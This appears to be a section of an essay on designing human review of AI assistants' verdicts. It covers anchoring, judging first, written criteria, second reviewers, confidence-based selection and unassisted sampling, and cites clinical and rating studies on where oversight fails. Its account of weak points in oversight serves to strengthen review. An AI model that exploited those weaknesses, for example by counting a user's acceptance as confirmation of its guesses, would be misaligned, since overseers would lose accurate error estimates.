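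The reply is stronger than it may look, because a prediction can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a person wants. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "approve" would almost always be right but would miss every veto. If the owner accepts nearly every verdict because she is tired, an accurate prediction of her clicks would reflect her tiredness. The prediction has to be about what she would endorse under good conditions, which is much harder to observe.

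The check must also use answers that the prediction has not influenced. In the labelling experiment, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the people whose labels it was scored against had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's labels had not changed. An assistant that shows the owner its guess about her wishes and counts her acceptance as confirmation would overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

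A tester who can compare an assistant's predictions with the owner's unassisted answers does not need a large number of checks. If the assistant correctly predicts her answers to all 300 questions in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind. The result may not hold for a new kind of decision, or after the owner takes on a business partner or decides to sell the hotel.

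Steiner's objection still holds against asking the owner about everything. Once an assistant has passed such a test, asking her to confirm each routine choice would add little information and take attention she needs elsewhere. But an installer who correctly predicts that she would sign the heating contract must still ask for her signature, because a prediction does not commit her to pay.

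## Review designs that protect independent judgement

If the hotel owner reads the assistant's verdict first, her own judgement tends to move towards it, and she can accept it with one click. A designer can change the order in which she sees information, the effort each choice takes, who else reviews the work, and which conclusions reach her. All of these changes take time. Most of the evidence about them comes from doctors and paid raters rather than users judging work meant for themselves.

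### Judging before seeing the verdict

In this design, the owner records her own answer before she sees the assistant's verdict, and may then revise it. The design is meant to reduce anchoring, because a verdict she hasn't seen cannot affect her first answer. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a question before they take advice on it.

Reviewers seem to judge more independently when they form a view before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it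 was wrong. Jain and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that forcing people to engage, for instance by requiring them to decide before they see the advice, can reduce over-reliance.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial that Schlicker and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which forming a view before seeing an AI's answer did not improve physicians' performance. The 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers cut in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that formed its own view first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

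Neely gives no margin of error for that gap, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The trial covered a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. But independent judgement should have helped most in the final block. Only 6 of the 48 physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

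A simple formula helps explain why judging first can fail. Suppose a yes-or-no verdict is wrong. If the owner's first answer was right, it contradicts the verdict, and she may stick to it. If her first answer was wrong, it matches the verdict, and she has no reason for a veto. Her catch rate is then roughly

$$c = a_w\,s,$$

where $a_w$ is her unassisted accuracy on the questions the assistant gets wrong, and $s$ is the share of her right answers that she keeps after seeing the verdict. With $a_w$ = 90% and $s$ = 80%, she catches 72% of errors. With $a_w$ = 54%, she catches 43%. Judging first can raise $s$, but it does little for $a_w$. This fits the freelancers who gave a first estimate barely better than chance and still deferred to GPT-4. In the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, which may have made the physicians' first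 answers worse too.

People also abandon right answers they have already recorded. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made 24 classifications alone and then reconsidered them with AI advice. Their overall accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, but it fell by 7% where the advice was wrong. They all judged alone first, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy would have fallen further if they had seen the advice from the start.

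The owner's answer can also influence the assistant. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which 70 physicians worked through written cases. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's answer included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when the AI went first. The comparison was exploratory and covered 58 exchanges, but it suggests that a system should hide the owner's first answer from the assistant. Otherwise, she may treat the assistant's agreement as independent support when her answer influenced it.

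Judging first takes time, and it works only for questions the owner can answer alone. She can say in a minute whether she would close the hotel for six weeks to save €3,000 a year, but she can't form her own view of a 120-page report in an evening, so the design may suit conclusions about her wishes better than technical ones. Her first answer is useful even if she later abandons it, because a tester can see how much she changed it after seeing the verdict, and the system can flag the disagreement for a closer look.

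### Writing the criteria first

Before she opens the report or the review, the owner could also write down what a good report must contain. She might require that the hotel stay open in March, that a local firm be able to service the system, and that guests not hear it at night. The assistant then finds the passages that bear on each point and marks any point for which it found none. This makes it harder for the assistant's idea of what matters to replace hers.

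Dietz argues that human experts should decide which pieces of information matter for each request, while a language model searches large amounts of output for them. When people instead correct scores that a model has already given, they anchor on those scores and may approve them without real scrutiny. If developers then feed the corrections back to the model, they spread the bias to the data that was supposed to remove it. Grading answers without model scores avoids this, but it is slow, and people struggle to sum up a long answer in one number.

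Only part of this argument has experimental support. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues concerns people who confirm or change a machine's assessment. Dietz says the alternative method has existed for over two decades and describes newer tools as work in progress, but reports no comparison between people who wrote criteria and people who corrected them. The related experiment on permission rules for AI agents is discouraging, because people who had written their own rules approved more excessive actions than people who hadn't.

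The assistant must still decide whether the report meets each criterion. It might conclude that guests won't hear the heat pump because the manufacturer gives a low noise level at ten metres, even though the nearest bedroom is three metres away. The owner would catch this only if she read the passage and noticed the distance. Dietz's group also hopes to help people create their criteria, and any criteria it suggests could anchor them just as suggested labels did.

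Because of criteria drift, a fixed list can also hold the owner to criteria she chose before she knew the options. She should be able to change the list, but the system should keep the first version and record what she had read before each change. A direct test would randomly assign some users to write criteria and others to edit the assistant's, then give them all a report with the same important omission.

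### Giving reasons for acceptance

If accepting takes one click and a veto takes an explanation, a tired user is likely to accept. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), notes that reviewers may have to explain why they rejected an output. These explanations help developers, but writing them makes a veto more work. Asking for a reason only when the user accepts makes accepting more work instead, while asking for one in both cases avoids favouring either choice.

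An owner can give a reason for her decision without having checked the conclusion. People in the choice blindness experiment readily justified choices they had never made, and an owner in a hurry could paste in the assistant's own explanation. It is better to ask her for something she can only get by looking, such as which line of the tariff she compared with the report. If the conclusion is about her wishes, she could be asked what she would be giving up.

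The closest evidence comes from teaching. Bihorac describes a trial, not yet peer reviewed, in which fourth-year medical students in China practised with different AI tools. One gave answers on request, while another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of students who had started with the reasoning prompts alone diagnosed a difficult case correctly. The figure was 14.4% for those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% for those who had practised without AI.

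The result suggests that having to explain their reasoning can improve people's later judgement. But it comes from one case, the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students, and none of them had to catch a wrong verdict. Doctors who had to discuss a drug alert with a pharmacist still overrode most alerts, so extra effort doesn't necessarily change what people decide.

If each reason takes 30 seconds to give, the owner would need more than eight hours to give reasons for 1,000 verdicts. She would do better to give them only for the conclusions that could change which system she buys.

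### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first misses through inattention or bias. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, each reviewer judges without knowing the other's decision. The sequential version leaves more room for reflection, but the second reviewer may anchor on the first one's decision. If the first reviewer has already deferred to the assistant, the second sees any wrong verdict as one that a person has also approved.

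The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the two reviewers' decisions are combined. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of wrong verdicts and vetoes 2% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can veto, together they catch 64% of wrong verdicts and veto about 4% of right ones. With an assistant that gets 10% of verdicts wrong, reversing the vetoed verdicts leaves 7.2% wrong, only slightly better than the 7.8% with one reviewer. If the system discards vetoed items instead, the error rate among the rest is 4.0%, compared with 6.4% with one reviewer. If both reviewers must agree before a veto counts, they catch only 16% of wrong verdicts.

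Real reviewers share blind spots. When Jain and colleagues tested raters without AI help, individuals were right 75.1% of the time. If each rater had an independent 75.1% chance of judging each sentence correctly, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority votes, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled most people, and more reviewers of the same kind would add little on those sentences, so the hotel owner would gain more from a heating engineer than from another hotel owner.

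A second reviewer at least doubles the hours of human work, and each reviewer may check less carefully because the other is there. An outsider also cannot decide what the owner wants. If she owns the hotel with her sister, the sister's judgement matters in its own right, and they have to resolve any disagreement between them rather than treat it as a mistake by one of them.

### Sending only selected items to the user

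If a developer has 10,000 conclusions to review and 100 hours of reviewers' time, reviewing them all allows 36 seconds for each. In one round of experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly one every four minutes. At that pace, 100 hours is enough for about 1,420 reviews.

To address fatigue and lack of time, the developer could spend those hours on the conclusions about which the assistant is least confident. Jain and colleagues used such a rule to select 280 of their 1,918 sentences (14.6%) for human review. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of these, compared with 12.3% of the full set. If the 10,000 conclusions followed the same pattern, people would review 1,460 of them in about 103 hours.

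| How the developer spends about 100 hours | Conclusions reviewed | Share of the assistant's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds on everything | 10,000 | 100% |
| Proper reviews of a random selection | 1,420 | 14% |
| Proper reviews of the least confident 14.6% | 1,460 | 47% |

About 577 of the assistant's roughly 1,230 errors are among the conclusions sent to people. Reviewers therefore see far more errors per hour than they would in a random selection. Errors are also no longer rare for them, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

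But people don't correct every error they see. Jain and colleagues give two figures, 67.3% and 69.3%, for how often individual raters without AI help were right on these difficult sentences. Replacing the assistant's verdict with one rater's answer on all 1,460 would reduce total errors from about 1,230 to between 1,100 and 1,130. The majority vote was right on 71.3%, which would reduce the total to about 1,070, but collecting 5.5 ratings per item at the same pace would take about 565 hours.

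Reviewers who spend 36 seconds on every conclusion may catch as many errors as they would if they were sent only some conclusions. Without help, people's answers contradicted 61.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts on the difficult sentences. If reviewers caught that share of the 577 errors sent to them, they would catch about 355. If they briefly reviewed everything, they would need to catch only 29% of the errors to match this. But they would also see about 8,770 correct verdicts, and would reject about 440 of them even if they wrongly vetoed only 5%.

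Selective review works only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on their varied set of questions. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Choosing by confidence raised it by 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The results from Jain and colleagues may therefore not carry over to other tasks, and a developer has to test whether the assistant's confidence tracks its accuracy on the work it will do.

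Xu and colleagues also tried sending people parts of a question. The AI divided each low-confidence question into smaller ones, answered them, and flagged those on which its confidence was below 0.8. People answered the flagged questions, and the AI combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It did not change on deception detection, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The samples were small, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

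The hotel owner might benefit from a similar division. The assistant could settle the tariffs it is confident about and ask her only whether the hotel may close in March. However, it might be wrongly confident that she would accept a closure. It should therefore ask her about any decision that depends on her wishes and has serious consequences, however confident it is.

### A random sample judged without AI

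In the developer's example, about 8,540 conclusions never reach a person, and about 653 of them are wrong. A log of the user's vetoes would not include these errors, since nobody had a chance to veto them. To learn about them, the developer can take a random sample of the unsent conclusions and have people judge the underlying items without seeing the assistant's verdicts.

Reviewers could make 142 such judgements in ten of the 100 hours. At the expected error rate of 7.6%, about 11 of the sampled verdicts would be wrong. If reviewers found exactly 11, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 4.4% to 13.3%, or roughly 375 to 1,140 wrong verdicts among the 8,540. Correcting the 11 would hardly improve the record, but the developer could use the estimate to judge whether the assistant's confidence deserves trust.

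The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human judgements. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on 20% of items, independently of the assistant. She would disagree with about 25% of its verdicts, although only 7.6% are wrong, and a developer who counted every disagreement as an error would badly underrate the assistant. A more careful reviewer could examine the roughly 35 disagreements, which would include, on average, 9 of the assistant's 11 errors. The other two would go undetected because the first reviewer had made the same mistake as the assistant.

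The unassisted sample also provides an up-to-date measure of how well people do alone, which Jain and colleagues found could change greatly with practice. Its answers, which the assistant has not influenced, show whether the assistant predicts the user's wishes correctly. The sample also gives reviewers regular practice without help.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after a decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't protect people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks when risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The hotel owner would have to sample before she signs the contract. With one report, she might check 20 figures chosen at random. Finding no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. One serious error would be a good reason to delay signing.

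### Authority, time, information and skill

A well-designed screen won't help a reviewer who cannot safely reject the system's conclusion. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its decisions, the agency to override it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. It also asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and training. In their work on the people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues also raise the concern that reviewers lose the skill they need to intervene.

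People with formal authority to override an AI system can still be unable or reluctant to use it. The EDPS describes a Polish system, in use from 2014 to 2019, that sorted jobseekers into categories for different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Doctors may be deterred by legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The hotel owner has no manager to fear, but her authority is of little use if her boiler is failing and she has no other proposal.

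How much time reviewers spend on each case depends on what the organisation rewards. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to review the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. An extra confirmation screen would not have helped, because those staff would have clicked through it.

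A reviewer can have time and authority and still pursue the wrong goal. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a reason to prefer the original user to a hired rater when their interests differ. But an owner can also be unfair to others, such as the staff who lose six weeks' wages.

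Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

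Training has limits too. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues that Bihorac describes, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who could consult flawed advice on three of six cases then scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate. Everyone took the course, so the trial doesn't show how much the course helped.

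It is unclear how quickly people lose skill when they work with AI. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they later performed without it. The later rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) reports that a Norwegian study of 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures found no significant change in unassisted performance. It also notes that the Polish researchers could not prove that AI caused the decline. A review system can check for loss of skill by comparing people's accuracy on the unassisted sample from year to year.

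### Can a veto excuse a flawed system?

In 2022, Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A company can answer criticism of an inaccurate assistant by saying that the user has the final say. If the user rarely catches the assistant's errors, the veto makes it easier to sell without making it safer, and the user may be blamed for the errors she misses.

The EDPS also warns that organisations may put off testing and improving a system because they expect people to catch its mistakes. Its examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The providers had assumed that oncologists would notice, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

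One reply is that oversight should add to a system's reliability and never make up for a lack of it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions alone. In the heating review, the developer would therefore have to show that the assistant's factual conclusions are accurate enough without the owner's veto. The veto could then reduce the remaining errors, but it could not make an unsafe product acceptable.

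Laux (2023), whose proposals the EDPS describes, also distrusts the human reviewers. An organisation would have to justify using the system, publish the results of tests of its human oversight, and disclose whether that oversight is real or symbolic. Reviewers would serve limited terms or rotate, more than one person would take part in decisions, and people affected could go to court. Neely suggests a simpler test, in which executives measure how often reviewers catch planted errors and set limits beyond which the machine must defer.

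These replies answer the objection only if a poor result has consequences. If a company measures a 14% catch rate and keeps advertising human review, it confirms Green's point. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system.

The objection is weaker where the conclusion concerns the user's own wishes. A more accurate assistant can save the owner from having to check a tariff, but it cannot agree to a six-week closure on her behalf. Even there, a company could use her click to avoid blame if it had told her about the savings but not the closure.
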